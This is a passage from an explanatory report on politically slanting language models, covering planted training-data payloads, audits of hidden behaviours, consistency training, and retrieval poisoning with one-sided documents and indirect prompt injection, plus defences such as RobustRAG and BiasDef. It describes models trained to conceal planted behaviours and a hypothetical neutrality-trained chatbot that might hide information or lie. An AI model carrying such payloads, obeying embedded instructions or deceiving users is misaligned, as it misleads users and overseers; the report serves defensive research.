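| When it takes effect | After the next round of training | At once, for everyone who uses the service |
| How long it lasts | Until someone retrains or replaces the model | Until someone edits the prompt |
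| How to find it | Ask about the right subject, or examine the training data | Read the prompt, or compare answers with and without it |

An operator can't reliably cancel a trained payload with a better system prompt. When Yan and colleagues told their poisoned Alpaca models to avoid bias, the slant hardly changed. The same instruction worked better on a poisoned GPT-3.5, where it reduced negative answers about Biden from 29% to 12%, but the rate for an unpoisoned copy was only 0.5%. Newer models follow instructions more closely, so the instruction might work better on them.

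A developer who wanted to influence the public might also choose training over a system prompt because users can sometimes get a chatbot to reveal its prompt, and a reviewer can find the text in company logs. Yan and colleagues point out that a trained payload avoids both risks. But training one takes more work, and a careless version may affect other subjects or damage the model, as some of the attempts by Das and colleagues did.

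Publishing system prompts makes tampering easier to spot, but only if the published text is complete and current. Willison found that a line xAI blamed for the antisemitic posts was missing from the history of its published prompts, and suggested that xAI publish every change automatically. Most companies disclosed less than xAI. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published no system prompts for their leading models, and that Meta and DeepSeek did not disclose their chatbots' prompts. In April 2026, Willison described Anthropic as the only major developer that published its chat products' prompts, although xAI also lists a public collection of Grok prompts.

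Publishing a model's weights doesn't expose a payload trained into it in the same way, because nobody can read billions of numbers as instructions. CrowdStrike had the complete DeepSeek-R1 model and could run it as often as it liked, but could not determine why the code changed.

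## Defences in the training data and in the model

CrowdStrike had only the finished DeepSeek-R1. A developer also has the training data, earlier versions of the model and control over its design, so it can look for manipulation at several stages.

### Choosing sources and recording their origin

A developer first has to decide whose text to use. Hu and colleagues recommend preferring trusted sources, giving anonymous web text less weight and screening the rest for planted material. Provenance records make these choices easier by showing where each document came from, when the developer collected it and who has processed it since. If a supplier turns out to have tampered with its data, the developer can use the records to find everything from that supplier and identify the models trained on it.

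These measures work best against a known bad source. They do little when someone adds text to someone else's page, because a comment under a newspaper article has the newspaper's web address. They also miss text that has spread to other sites, as Chinese state media text had in Waight and colleagues' study.

Choosing trustworthy sources can also change a corpus's political balance. In OLMo 2's quality-filtered data, news outlets were a much more important source of left-leaning text than of right-leaning text, so a developer who favoured them over blogs might unintentionally discard more right-leaning text. Measuring the balance before and after each selection step would at least reveal the change.

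### Filters, duplicates and unusual examples

Next, the developer removes unwanted text from the chosen sources. Ordinary filters discard spam, garbled pages and pages in the wrong language. Graf and colleagues found that such filters also discard most pages with a planted comment, but usually because of the rest of the page. Nothing in a fluent paragraph about tax policy would cause a quality filter to reject it, whoever wrote it.

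Deduplication removes repeated copies of a text. It should help against someone who posts one passage thousands of times, since the *Hubble* experiments showed that models memorise a passage better when the corpus contains more copies. It helps less against paraphrases, or against official phrases that recur in otherwise different pages, which is how most of the Chinese state text appeared.

A filter can also introduce a slant. *TraceGuard* (2026), which describes a filter for multimodal training data, warns that removing more legitimate examples from some sources than from others may change the make-up of the corpus. Even an accurate filter can do this when poison is rare. Suppose 500 of 50,000 examples are poisoned, and a filter catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the clean ones. It removes 450 poisoned examples and 2,475 clean ones. If most of the clean examples it removes come from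 one side's publications, the remaining dataset will lean towards the other side.

Anomaly detection looks for examples that differ from the rest of a dataset. It works well when poisoned examples contain odd words or off-topic answers, but a political payload can consist of ordinary, well-written text. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports tests of three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge on poisoned examples that resembled normal training data. Most configurations found none. The attack aimed to extract private data, but political text that looks normal would be just as hard to detect.

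Other detectors examine the model's internal activity while it processes each example. According to *BhashaGuard* (2026), a study of poisoning in Hindi, researchers developed these mainly for convolutional networks, an older design common in image recognition, and some need a rough estimate of how much of the data is poisoned. Other defences need a trusted clean dataset for comparison, which may not exist for languages with little digital text. Graf and colleagues expect those languages to be more exposed to planted text.

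*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that some poisoned fine-tuning datasets survived every data filter tested. A dataset that passes its filters may therefore still be unsafe, so a developer also needs to know where the data came from and to audit the trained model.

### Training on clean or labelled data

If poison gets through, later training might remove it. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes defences of this kind, which need access to the model's internals and a small clean dataset. Fine-tuning on clean conversations greatly weakened the company preferences that Graf and colleagues planted, at least in their larger models. Such training is much less reliable against behaviour that depends on a trigger, because clean examples seldom contain the trigger. Hu and colleagues' backdoors survived instruction tuning, training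 on preferred answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, all with clean data. In Clarke and colleagues' experiments, clean examples sometimes strengthened the triggered behaviour.

A developer who knows that a dataset is slanted could label the slant instead of discarding the data. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, using Llama-3.1-8B and articles written from four political positions, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. They trained one copy of the model on the articles alone, a second on the articles with correct labels for their positions, and a third on the articles with the same labels in random order. They then gave the models a new label, "unbiased", and tested them on Anthropic's 1,350 paired requests.

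The copy trained without labels treated both sides evenly in 49.8% of pairs, the one with random labels in 49.4% and the one with correct labels in 64.8%. The original model, which had seen none of the articles, scored 82.0%. Correct labels therefore prevented a little under half of the damage, but leaving out the slanted articles would have kept the model more even-handed. The grader was a Claude model closely related to the one that wrote the articles, and Harris and colleagues treat the result only as evidence of the effect's direction. The method also depends on knowing each text's slant, which a manipulator would try to hide.

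### Auditing the finished model

An audit looks for unwanted behaviour by questioning the model or examining its internals. The main difficulty is that the auditor doesn't know which subject to ask about. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well an automated auditor handles this. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit to it. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another was scepticism towards AI regulation that appeared only when specific legislation came up.

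The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. Using only ordinary conversation, it guessed correctly at least once in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. It had another model write many varied openings, which the tested model then continued as plain text. Tools that read or changed the tested model's internal activity were less useful on average, and one reduced the success rate to 22.3% by making models report faults they did not have.

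The right tool can make a large difference to a political audit. Without extra tools, the auditor found the behaviour in one of 16 runs on one version of the model that was sceptical of AI regulation. A tool that breaks the model's internal activity into recognisable topics pointed the auditor towards regulation and raised the number to eight runs, while the plain-text tool raised it to 15.

The auditor's success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over all tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. The hardest group had learned the behaviour from example conversations and received the stronger training against confessing. On these models, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. A more capable auditor would probably do better, but an audit that finds nothing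 is still weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour.

A developer can make the search easier by comparing the suspect model with its original. *Distill to Detect* (Talaei, Chinta and colleagues, 2026) did this for two planted preferences, one for owls and one for the soft drink Fanta. Neither appeared in conversations about other subjects, but each slightly changed the probabilities of the model's next words everywhere. The researchers trained a small add-on that made the original model imitate the suspect's probabilities. The add-on was too small to copy every difference, so it mainly learned the most consistent one, the planted preference, and expressed it much more openly than the suspect did.

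Petri, an automated auditing tool from Anthropic, found the owl preference in 37% of sessions with the suspect model and in 70% with the original model plus the add-on. For Fanta, the rate rose from 33% to 100%. Larger add-ons were much less effective because they also copied the differences that had hidden the preference. Talaei and colleagues tested small models, mainly one with 3 billion parameters, and think the add-on succeeded partly because it resembled the method that had planted the preferences. The success with Fanta may not extend to political slant, which may consist of many small differences in framing rather than one favourite answer.

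*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes another way to search for hidden behaviours without knowing the trigger. The researchers fine-tuned a limited number of a model's parameters on a small, fixed set of examples, which brought out hidden behaviours even when the examples did not closely match them. They have not yet compared the method with other audits.

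Researchers planted the behaviours in most of these tests, and Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise more diffusely. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) proposes Chinese models as a more realistic test, because their developers built political censorship into the weights of models intended for actual use.

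### Consistency training

An audit can find a slant but does not remove it. In May 2026, Phan and colleagues published a training method for reducing covert political bias, which is the uneven treatment of matching requests from opposite political sides. They took Wikipedia's list of controversial issues, used a language model to select about 500 that divide the American left and right, and made two sets of 500 prompts from them.

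The first set contains requests to explain how good or bad a particular position, policy or politician is. For each issue, the researchers generated matching requests about both sides. A judge model scores each answer for helpfulness, from refusals at the bottom to specific, well-supported answers at the top. This discourages the model from helping one side while refusing or lecturing the other.

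The second set simply asks the model to describe each issue. Here the judge compares the answer with two reference answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro, one with a hidden left-wing slant and one with a hidden right-wing slant. The answer then earns a reward:

reward = balance × substance

An answer scores 4 for balance if it is midway between the two references, 2 if it slants moderately and 1 if it slants as strongly as a reference answer. It scores 3 for substance if it reaches a reasoned conclusion, 1 if it avoids taking a position and 0 if it says almost nothing. The total is the product of the two scores, so a balanced and substantive answer earns 12, a balanced but evasive one 4, and a substantive but strongly slanted one 3. An empty answer earns 0, whereas adding the scores would reward it for its balance.

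The researchers mix the two sets because training on only one would encourage a shortcut, either vague answers or one-sided ones. During training, the judge scores each answer separately and, despite the method's name, never compares the answers to two matching requests. When the researchers test the model on such pairs, it treats them more evenly.

Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open-weight model, and used GPT-5.5 as the judge for the first two measures below.

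| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment Consistency (even framing) | 20.9% | 61.5% |
| Helpfulness Consistency (substantive help) | 51.6% | 95.1% |
| Even-handedness on Anthropic's paired requests | 82% | 98% |
| Refusals on Anthropic's paired requests | 4% | 0% |
| Position on a US policy axis (Joe Biden −9.4, Mitt Romney +9.5) | −8.1 | −5.0 |

Training raised the model's Sentiment Consistency score from 20.9% to 61.5%, which cut the gap to a perfect 100% by about half. The highest score among the other models in the study, including older ones, was 48.6%. The size of the improvement depends on the judge. The trained model scored only 45.2% when DeepSeek V4 Pro was the judge, but it had the highest score with all four judges. The model's own policy preferences also moved towards the centre but remained clearly left of it.

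The training also changed the model's results on a test very different from the training prompts. Phan and colleagues asked the model to choose between outcomes that affected different numbers of people from different groups, and used its choices to calculate how much it valued each group relative to political moderates. Before training, the values for groups such as liberals and conservatives differed from that of moderates by a factor of about 28 on average. Training reduced this to about five, which is still a large difference.

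A system prompt did not achieve the same result. It made answers more balanced largely by making them more guarded. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness, its Sentiment Consistency rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but its Helpfulness Consistency fell from 64.3% to 52.4%.

How consistency training affects other abilities is less clear. Phan and colleagues state that it preserves overall helpfulness, but they measured helpfulness on political requests, which gives little evidence about mathematics or coding. The training could also make a model more willing to write one-sided material on request. The judge limits this risk by giving its top helpfulness score only to answers that acknowledge strong counterarguments.

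The result also depends on the reference answers. If the left-wing reference is more extreme than the right-wing one, the model learns to treat an off-centre midpoint as balanced. In an audit of models that could write the references, 97.6% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's pairs were distinct enough to use, compared with 44.6% of GPT-5.5's. The method covers only single answers, not long conversations.

Consistency training suits inherited bias better than deliberate poisoning. Phan and colleagues started from an ordinary model, so they did not show that the method removes a planted slant. The method might still reduce a broad planted slant, because the reward depends on the model's answers, not on how the slant arose. A payload about a minor candidate would be harder to remove, because the candidate is unlikely to appear among 500 well-known controversies. The reward would then never apply to the slanted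 answers, and Hu and colleagues' results suggest that a triggered behaviour can survive reinforcement learning on other subjects.

### Separable components, voting and steering

A developer can also limit what untrusted data can change by leaving the main model's weights fixed and training a separate add-on with that data. Sheshadri and colleagues planted their hidden behaviours in such add-ons, so removing the add-on restores the original Llama. The developer can ask the model the same political questions with and without the add-on and calculate the shift in the bias score S. If the add-on proves harmful, the developer can remove it without retraining the main model.

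This protection depends on suspecting the right dataset and keeping its effects separate. While the add-on is in use, it can slant answers just as any other training can. The approach suits a purchased fine-tuning dataset much better than web text from millions of authors, because creating an add-on for each author would be impractical.

Another approach is to split the training data into parts, train a separate model on each and let the models vote. Levine and Feizi proposed a method of this kind in 2021 for classifiers, programs that assign labels. Each document goes into only one part, so it can corrupt only one model. Suppose 35 of 50 models label an article "neutral" and 15 label it "partisan". An attacker would have to change at least ten votes even to produce a tie, and would therefore need poisoned documents in at least ten parts, however well the documents were disguised.

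The guarantee is much weaker for political influence on a chatbot. Propaganda on thousands of pages would end up in every part, as would any slant of the web as a whole. Each model also learns from only a fraction of the data, and voting on a label is much simpler than voting on an essay. The method therefore protects best against a small number of poisoned documents, and less well against bias inherited from a very large number of ordinary ones.

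Steering leaves the weights alone and changes the model's internal activity while it writes. Researchers first find a direction in that activity that separates, for example, left-wing from right-wing statements. They then subtract some of it at each step:

new activity = old activity − strength × direction

*Steering Towards Fairness* (2025) describes a version that derives directions from contrasting pairs of political statements, using either one layer of the network or a combination of several. In *Bias Beyond Borders*, Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026) extended the idea across languages. A direction found in English may not match the political divide in Urdu, so they first aligned the directions for other languages with the English one. They also made the correction stronger when the model's next-word prediction was more confident, assuming that confident answers need more correction.

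In Nadeem and colleagues' measurements, steering brought Political Compass scores close to neutral in most languages. The effect was strong in DeepSeek-LLM-7B and moderate in Mistral-7B, which still varied more between languages. Automated checks found little loss of quality. However, any movement towards zero counts as an improvement, so a model that stopped taking positions would also score well. Nadeem and colleagues acknowledge other limits, including the use of English as the reference, reliance on the Compass's two axes and the small size of both models.

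*CogBias* (2026) used steering to reduce several cognitive biases in models with 70 and 72 billion parameters, but it did not study political biases. Steering is also likely to miss a narrow payload, such as hostility towards one senator. A general left–right direction may have little to do with that hostility, and a developer who doesn't know about the hostility can't look for a matching direction.

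### Disclosure and neutrality rules

All of these defences depend on the developer wanting to use them. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has added some outside scrutiny by requiring companies that release new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. On the official template, companies list the main datasets and, for text collected from the web, the largest domains.

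Such a summary could show whether a state news agency was a major source. It would not show a comment planted on someone else's page, or official phrases scattered across thousands of small sites, because it does not list individual documents. It also does not cover what the operator later writes in the system prompt.

The United States has instead made rules about outputs. An executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Companies can show compliance by disclosing documents such as system prompts, specifications and evaluations, and these documents could expose some deliberate slants.

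One objection to a neutrality rule is that it gives the government influence over what counts as neutral. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, which is a political judgement. A company that wants federal contracts has a reason to adopt that judgement, and may not want to maintain a separate model for everyone else. The order applies only to government purchases, so it is much weaker than China's requirement that AI services uphold socialist values. In both cases, though, the state decides which views need correcting.

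Defining neutrality by its effects on people does not avoid the problem. Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* considers training a chatbot until conversations with it have almost no effect on how people intend to vote. Because this training would penalise any change of mind, even one based on good reasons, the chatbot might argue against users who were about to change their minds, hide important information from them or even lie. This objection applies less to a disclosure rule, because such a rule does not require a government to define the political centre.

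## One-sided documents in retrieved information, and defences against them

A chatbot can give slanted answers even after its developer has cleaned the training data and audited the model, because its answers also depend on the documents it retrieves when a user asks a question. Those documents can slant an answer without containing anything false, so the many defences that look for errors or odd wording can miss them.

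### How retrieval works

In retrieval-augmented generation, a program called an encoder turns every passage in a database into a vector, a long list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. When a user asks a question, the encoder turns the question into a vector as well, and the system calculates how close it is to each passage, usually with cosine similarity:

similarity(q, d) = E(q) · E(d) / (|E(q)| × |E(d)|)

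E(q) is the question's vector and E(d) is the passage's. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two vectors and adding the results. Dividing by the vectors' lengths gives a value of 1 if they point in exactly the same direction. The system fetches the passages with the highest similarity, often three or five, and puts them in the model's prompt with the question. The model then writes an answer based on them.

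This calculation measures relevance, not truth or balance. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether their city should charge drivers to enter the centre. The database has three passages on the subject, and the system fetches three. An opponent of the charge then publishes two more, both accurate.

| Passage | Stance | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic fell after another city introduced a charge | For | 0.80 |
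| How the charge would work | Neutral | 0.78 |
| Shops inside another city's zone lost customers | Against | 0.76 |
| Added: low-paid shift workers would pay as much as executives | Against | 0.84 |
| Added: another city's cameras cost more than planned | Against | 0.82 |

At first the model reads one passage for the charge, one against it and one neutral explanation. After the additions, it reads two against and one for, and the neutral explanation has been pushed out. If "for" counts as +1, "against" as −1 and neutral as 0, the average stance falls from 0 to −0.33. A faithful summary will now lean against the charge, although every sentence in it is true.

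### False claims, embedded instructions and selective truths

Some planted passages are false. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a passage claiming that Mount Fuji is the world's highest mountain. The question of which mountain is highest has a right answer, so a system can check the claim against other sources or against what the model learned in training.

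A page can also contain an embedded instruction, which is text addressed to the model rather than to human readers. It might tell the model to disregard its operator's instructions. The model may follow this text, when it should only read it, because it arrives in the same prompt as the legitimate instructions. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

A selective truth gives accurate facts that favour one side and leaves out the rest, as opinion columns and campaign leaflets do. It contains no commands. In *Epistemic Bias Injection*, Wu and Saxena (2025) use the title term for planting such passages to crowd out other views. They define the attack by the shift in answers that an outsider covertly causes, so they don't need to decide what a neutral answer would be.

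### How far answers and opinions moved

*FlippedRAG* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the Chen and colleagues who built IdeoINST) tested planted documents on 30 controversial questions from ProCon.org, a website that collects arguments for and against public issues. The researchers could question the chatbot but had no access to its internal workings. The chatbot read three passages per question and ran on Llama-3-8B, Mixtral or Vicuna, all open-weight models from 2024 or earlier.

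The paper's summary reports an average 50% shift in the polarity of answers, meaning the share of answers that moved towards the chosen side, including those that moved only from opposition to neutrality. In the detailed results, that share averages about 41% and ranges from 30% to 57%, depending on the model, the encoder and the chosen side. On a scale where 0 is opposed, 1 neutral and 2 supportive, answers moved by about 0.46 on average. When the researchers asked the unaltered system the same questions twice, 7% to 10% of the answers changed, so chance explains only a small part of the effect.

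Chen and colleagues also asked 54 people to use the chatbot, half before the documents were altered and half after, and then rate three policies from 1 to 7. Those who used the altered version were 0.67 points more favourable to genetically modified organisms, 0.89 points less favourable to corporate income tax and 2.04 points less favourable to medical aid in dying, all in the intended direction. The differences average 1.2 points, or 20% of the scale's range, which is presumably the "20% shift in user cognition" in the paper's summary. Over half of that average comes from medical aid in dying. Participants gave their ratings soon after using the chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect lasts.

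In *Topic-FlipRAG*, an overlapping team (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) targeted a whole subject rather than a single question. They had a language model write dozens of questions that users might ask about each ProCon topic, then tested chatbots running on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, again with three retrieved passages. The answers moved by about 0.49 on the same 0-to-2 scale. However, this measure counts movement in either direction, and answers from the unaltered system already varied by about 0.24, so the manipulation added only about 0.25.

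In this team's user study, 27 students used the clean system and 27 used the altered one, which gave answers slanted in favour of becoming vegetarian and against colonising space. On a scale from 0 to 1, average support for becoming vegetarian was 0.45 among students who used the clean system and 0.61 among those who used the altered one. Average support for colonising space was 0.76 and 0.59 respectively.

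These methods may work less well on newer models. *Confundo* (2026) reports a retest of both on Qwen3-8B, which tends to answer controversial questions neutrally. Neither made the model's answers strongly negative, though a newer method did. The retest measured the emotional tone of the answers rather than their stance, so its results aren't directly comparable with earlier ones.

Current models are still vulnerable to plain one-sided text. In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) planted model-written documents on 42 controversial topics, without wording designed to raise their rankings. Two people checked 252 of the 588 documents and judged that all 252 clearly took one side and made claims supported by their sources. The researchers then scored answers to 210 questions as +1 (supportive), 0 (neutral) or −1 (opposed) and averaged the scores.

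With no planted documents, Claude Opus 4.8's average was +0.04. When planted supportive documents made up 18.9% of the ProCon documents on a typical topic, its average was +0.37, so its supportive answers outnumbered its opposed ones by 37 percentage points. Opposing documents moved it to −0.33. At a share of 6.4%, the average was still +0.12 with supportive documents and −0.13 with opposing ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Llama 4 Maverick moved by similar or larger amounts in both directions, while Gemma 4 31B moved clearly only towards support.

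### Fact-checking and text filters

Fact-checking cannot detect a one-sided document if every claim in it is true. Wu and Saxena ran WikiCheck, a tool that compares sentences with Wikipedia, on both planted and ordinary passages. For about 70% of the sentences in each group, it found too little information to make a judgement. It rated 73% to 79% of the remaining sentences in planted passages as supported, compared with 63% in ordinary passages. A filter that removed passages with many doubtful sentences would therefore tend to remove more ordinary passages than planted ones.

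Filters that look for unnatural writing do little better. Gong and colleagues measured perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text, and found that the scores of their planted documents overlapped too much with those of ordinary ones for any threshold to separate them.

Other defences are meant to disrupt the ranking that puts planted documents at the top. When Chen and colleagues had the system reword the user's question before searching, the share of answers that moved towards support fell from 63% to 40%. Gong and colleagues reordered the results with a second encoder, which also helped somewhat. These measures work against documents tailored to a particular search system, but they should help much less against an accurate, one-sided article that ranks highly because it is relevant to the question.

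### Answering from each passage separately

Xiang and colleagues proposed a defence called RobustRAG, which limits how much any one passage can affect the answer. It divides the retrieved passages into small groups, and the model answers the question from each group separately. A program extracts the keywords from each answer, counts how many answers contain each one, and keeps the most frequent. For example, if nine answers mention Everest and one mentions Fuji, the program drops Fuji. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages again.

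On a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly when there was no attack. For 38% of the questions, Xiang and colleagues could prove mathematically that the answer would stay correct whatever a small number of malicious passages contained. In tests of actual attacks with false claims and embedded instructions, RobustRAG reduced the attacks' success rate from over 90% to about 10%.

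However, the useful honest passages must outnumber the malicious ones. This is hardest to achieve in a data void, a topic with few reliable sources, because whoever writes about it can supply most of what the system retrieves.

Another problem is that RobustRAG only partly protects answers to opinion questions. With it in place, FlippedRAG still moved 40% of answers towards support and 47% towards opposition, compared with 63% and 53% without it. Chen and colleagues point out that a false factual claim usually adds one wrong answer, whereas an opinionated passage contains many slanted words and phrases, some of which remain after RobustRAG's count. Honest passages on a controversial question also disagree with one another, so there may be no majority answer for RobustRAG to recover.

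RobustRAG worked much better against embedded instructions. In the same experiment, it reduced the share of answers that the instructions moved from 27% to 17% in one direction and from 50% to 13% in the other, not far above the 7% to 10% that changed by chance. An instruction can only affect the answer from its own group of passages, and the other answers outvote it. *PRA-RAG* (2026) describes a newer defence that also combines results from separate groups of passages, but its tests use factual questions, so they don't show whether it does better on opinions.

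### Diversity, sceptical prompts and quotas

If the retrieved passages all favour one side, the system could choose a more varied set. A common method is maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which selects passages one at a time, rewarding similarity to the question and penalising similarity to passages already selected.

Yang and colleagues compared MMR with a fixed quota of two supportive documents, two opposed and one neutral, using a small classifier they had trained to label each retrieved document. They also tested a prompt that warned the model its documents might be unbalanced and told it to weigh the best evidence on each side equally. The table shows the average stance of Claude Opus 4.8's answers at the highest share of planted documents. Zero means that supportive and opposed answers were equally common.

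| Defence | Supportive documents planted | Opposing documents planted |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.37 | −0.33 |
| Warning prompt only | +0.26 | −0.29 |
| Five documents at random from the top 20 | +0.33 | −0.23 |
| MMR | +0.20 | −0.15 |
| Quota | +0.15 | +0.04 |
| Quota and warning prompt | +0.02 | +0.02 |

The warning prompt helped least when the planted documents were opposed. Telling a model to consider both sides can help it discount weak arguments, but can't supply good evidence for one side if the documents contain none. Wu and Saxena also told their models to think critically about the passages, but the answers of all three models, including GPT-4.1, still reflected the planted slant.

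MMR let through slightly fewer planted documents than the quota did, yet its answers were further from zero when those documents expressed opposition. This is because MMR selects passages that vary in content, which doesn't ensure that they vary in opinion. In the driving charge example, the passages about shift workers and camera costs have little in common except their opposition to the charge, so MMR could select both. When the planted documents expressed support, the difference between MMR and the quota was small enough to be due to chance.

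Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026) found in *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* that a balanced set of documents doesn't guarantee a balanced answer, even when no attacker is involved. They gave models one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning news article for each of 1,907 questions. They split the articles into single facts and used another model to label as slanted those that might sway a reader if included selectively. Answers from eight Llama and Qwen models reproduced between 41% and 66% of the slanted facts from each side. Larger and newer models were no better, although the largest had only 72 billion parameters.

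A short instruction to be neutral reduced slanted facts from 10% to 6.7% of the content of Qwen2-7B's answers, but it also reduced their coverage of ordinary facts from 54% to 43%. Training the model to prefer less slanted answers reduced the slanted share to 2.4% and coverage to 21%. The model became less biased mainly by leaving things out. People agree only moderately on which facts are slanted, so the exact percentages matter less than this trade-off.

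### Measuring stance with the polarization score

A quota needs a classifier trained on examples with stance labels. Wu and Saxena instead measure stance directly from the vectors that a retrieval system already uses. They start with a small set of passages that take different positions on the same question. Because the subject is the same throughout, stance should be the main way in which the passages differ. A standard technique called principal component analysis finds the direction, u, along which their vectors vary most. The polarization score of any passage d is its position along that direction:

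PS(d) = u · E(d)

Real vectors contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the idea. Suppose a supportive passage has the vector (0.8, 0.6), an opposing one (0.8, −0.6) and a neutral one (1, 0). The second number varies much more than the first, so u is (0, 1) and the three scores are 0.6, −0.6 and 0. The calculation works without stance labels, so someone has to read a few passages to find out which end of the scale means support.

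To check the score, Wu and Saxena had GPT-5.2 rate 350 passages on 50 questions on a scale from strongly opposed to strongly supportive. The average rank correlation between the ratings and the polarization scores was 0.91, where 1 means an identical order. This is strong evidence that the score tracks stance on questions with two clear sides. It would be less suitable for a debate with three or four positions, because a single line can't represent them all. If the initial passages differed more in style than in opinion, the score might measure style.

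Wu and Saxena define epistemic bias as the polarization score after the attack minus the score before it, the same kind of comparison as the change in S.

### The BiasDef filter

Their defence, BiasDef, is based on the same score. A planted passage must be highly relevant to be retrieved and one-sided to have an effect. Planted passages should therefore form a group near the top of the ranking, with polarization scores unlike those of the passages below.

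To find the boundary of that group, BiasDef takes the 20 most relevant passages and tries many similarity values as a cut-off. It chooses the value at which the polarization scores of the passages above differ most from those of the passages below. It then drops every passage above the cut-off and gives the model the five most relevant of the rest. Wu and Saxena prove that this separates planted passages from ordinary ones perfectly if every planted passage is more relevant than every ordinary one. In practice, some planted passages rank among the ordinary ones.

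The main test of BiasDef used 452 controversial questions and a database of Wikipedia pages. Compared with no defence, BiasDef reduced the shift in answers 5.1-fold for Llama-3-8B, 6.3-fold for a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and 8.6-fold for GPT-4.1. On two other datasets, with less open-ended questions, the reductions were 2.5-fold and 4.9-fold. With MMR, the DeepSeek model's answers shifted 4.3 times as far as with BiasDef.

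BiasDef kept all planted passages away from the model for over 70% of the questions. In the heaviest attacks, though, about a fifth of the passages the model received were still planted. The test that showed the large reductions also favours the method somewhat, because the same polarization score was used to choose the planted text, filter it and measure the result. Human ratings of the final answers would be a more independent check.

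### Minority views and lopsided evidence

BiasDef has no information about who wrote a passage or why. In the example of the driving charge, a cut-off at 0.81 would remove both added passages and restore the original three. If a union of shift workers had written one of the added passages and the city's auditor the other, both in good faith, the passages' vectors would be unchanged and BiasDef would still remove them.

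The filter removes whatever the most relevant group of passages argues, so it could remove a legitimate minority view. The risk is probably greatest when the people who hold that view write about the exact question and everyone else mentions the question only in passing. The filter could also remove a majority view for the same reason.

The filter also removes relevant passages when there is no attack. Without BiasDef, the five passages given to the model included 64% of those that human assessors had marked as relevant, but with it they included 56%, a loss of about an eighth. It isn't clear from this average whether some viewpoints lost more than others, which would be the most important thing to know before using the filter on political questions.

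BiasDef passes the most relevant of the remaining passages to the model without forcing a balance between sides, so if most of the honest evidence supports one side, most of the passages the model receives will too.

A quota balances the retrieved documents whenever enough are available on each side. Yang and colleagues found that their quota and warning prompt did no harm when there was no attack. A grading model rated the answers' coverage of different arguments at 4.5 out of 5, up from 4.0, and their accuracy hardly changed. But every question they used had real evidence on both sides. On a question with a well-established answer, retrieving two documents for and two against would misrepresent what is known.

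In one of Wu and Saxena's examples, a chatbot first says the HPV vaccine has an established safety record and, after an attack, stresses that some experts have concerns. A quota could produce much the same answer without an attacker, by making the system search further down the rankings until it found two documents critical of the vaccine. To prevent this, an operator would have to decide which questions are open and which are settled, and on some political subjects people disagree about which are which.

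The quota also depends on its classifier, which misclassified at least one of the five chosen documents for 23% to 31% of the questions. If one side has no documents in the top 50, the system fills the empty places by relevance and may select the planted text.

Operators could use the polarization score more cautiously, to raise an alarm rather than delete anything. An operator who keeps old copies of the database can compare the average score of the passages retrieved for a question before and after new documents arrive. A sudden shift could come from a real event, such as a new study or a court ruling, so a person would still have to check the sources. Operators can also exclude publishers they already distrust, such as known state propaganda networks, but that does not block accurate, one-sided text from a source nobody has identified.

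## What audits of deployed chatbots find, and what biased chatbots do to opinion

The propaganda network most often accused of targeting chatbots is Pravda, a group of about 150 websites named after the Russian word for truth. It does no reporting of its own. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, and about 40 of them are in Russian and have addresses that refer to regions of Ukraine. According to EUvsDisinfo, an EU project that tracks Russian disinformation, the French agency Viginum exposed the network in February 2024 and called it Portal Kombat.

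A year later the American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, estimated that the network published at least 3 million articles a year. It warned that the sites seemed to be written for chatbots rather than people. The group called this "LLM grooming", which means publishing in bulk so that language models pick up the text in training or through web search.

### A third of answers or one in twenty

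The first widely reported figure came in March 2025 from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread since April 2022, and reported that the chatbots repeated the false claims 33% of the time. According to The Decoder, 48.2% of the answers identified the story as disinformation and 18.2% were inconclusive.

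Sadeghi and Blachez quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, as evidence of intent. He told Russian officials that by pushing their narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark doesn't show that the effort succeeded. Pravda copies its stories from elsewhere, so when a chatbot repeats one, the story may have come from the original source.

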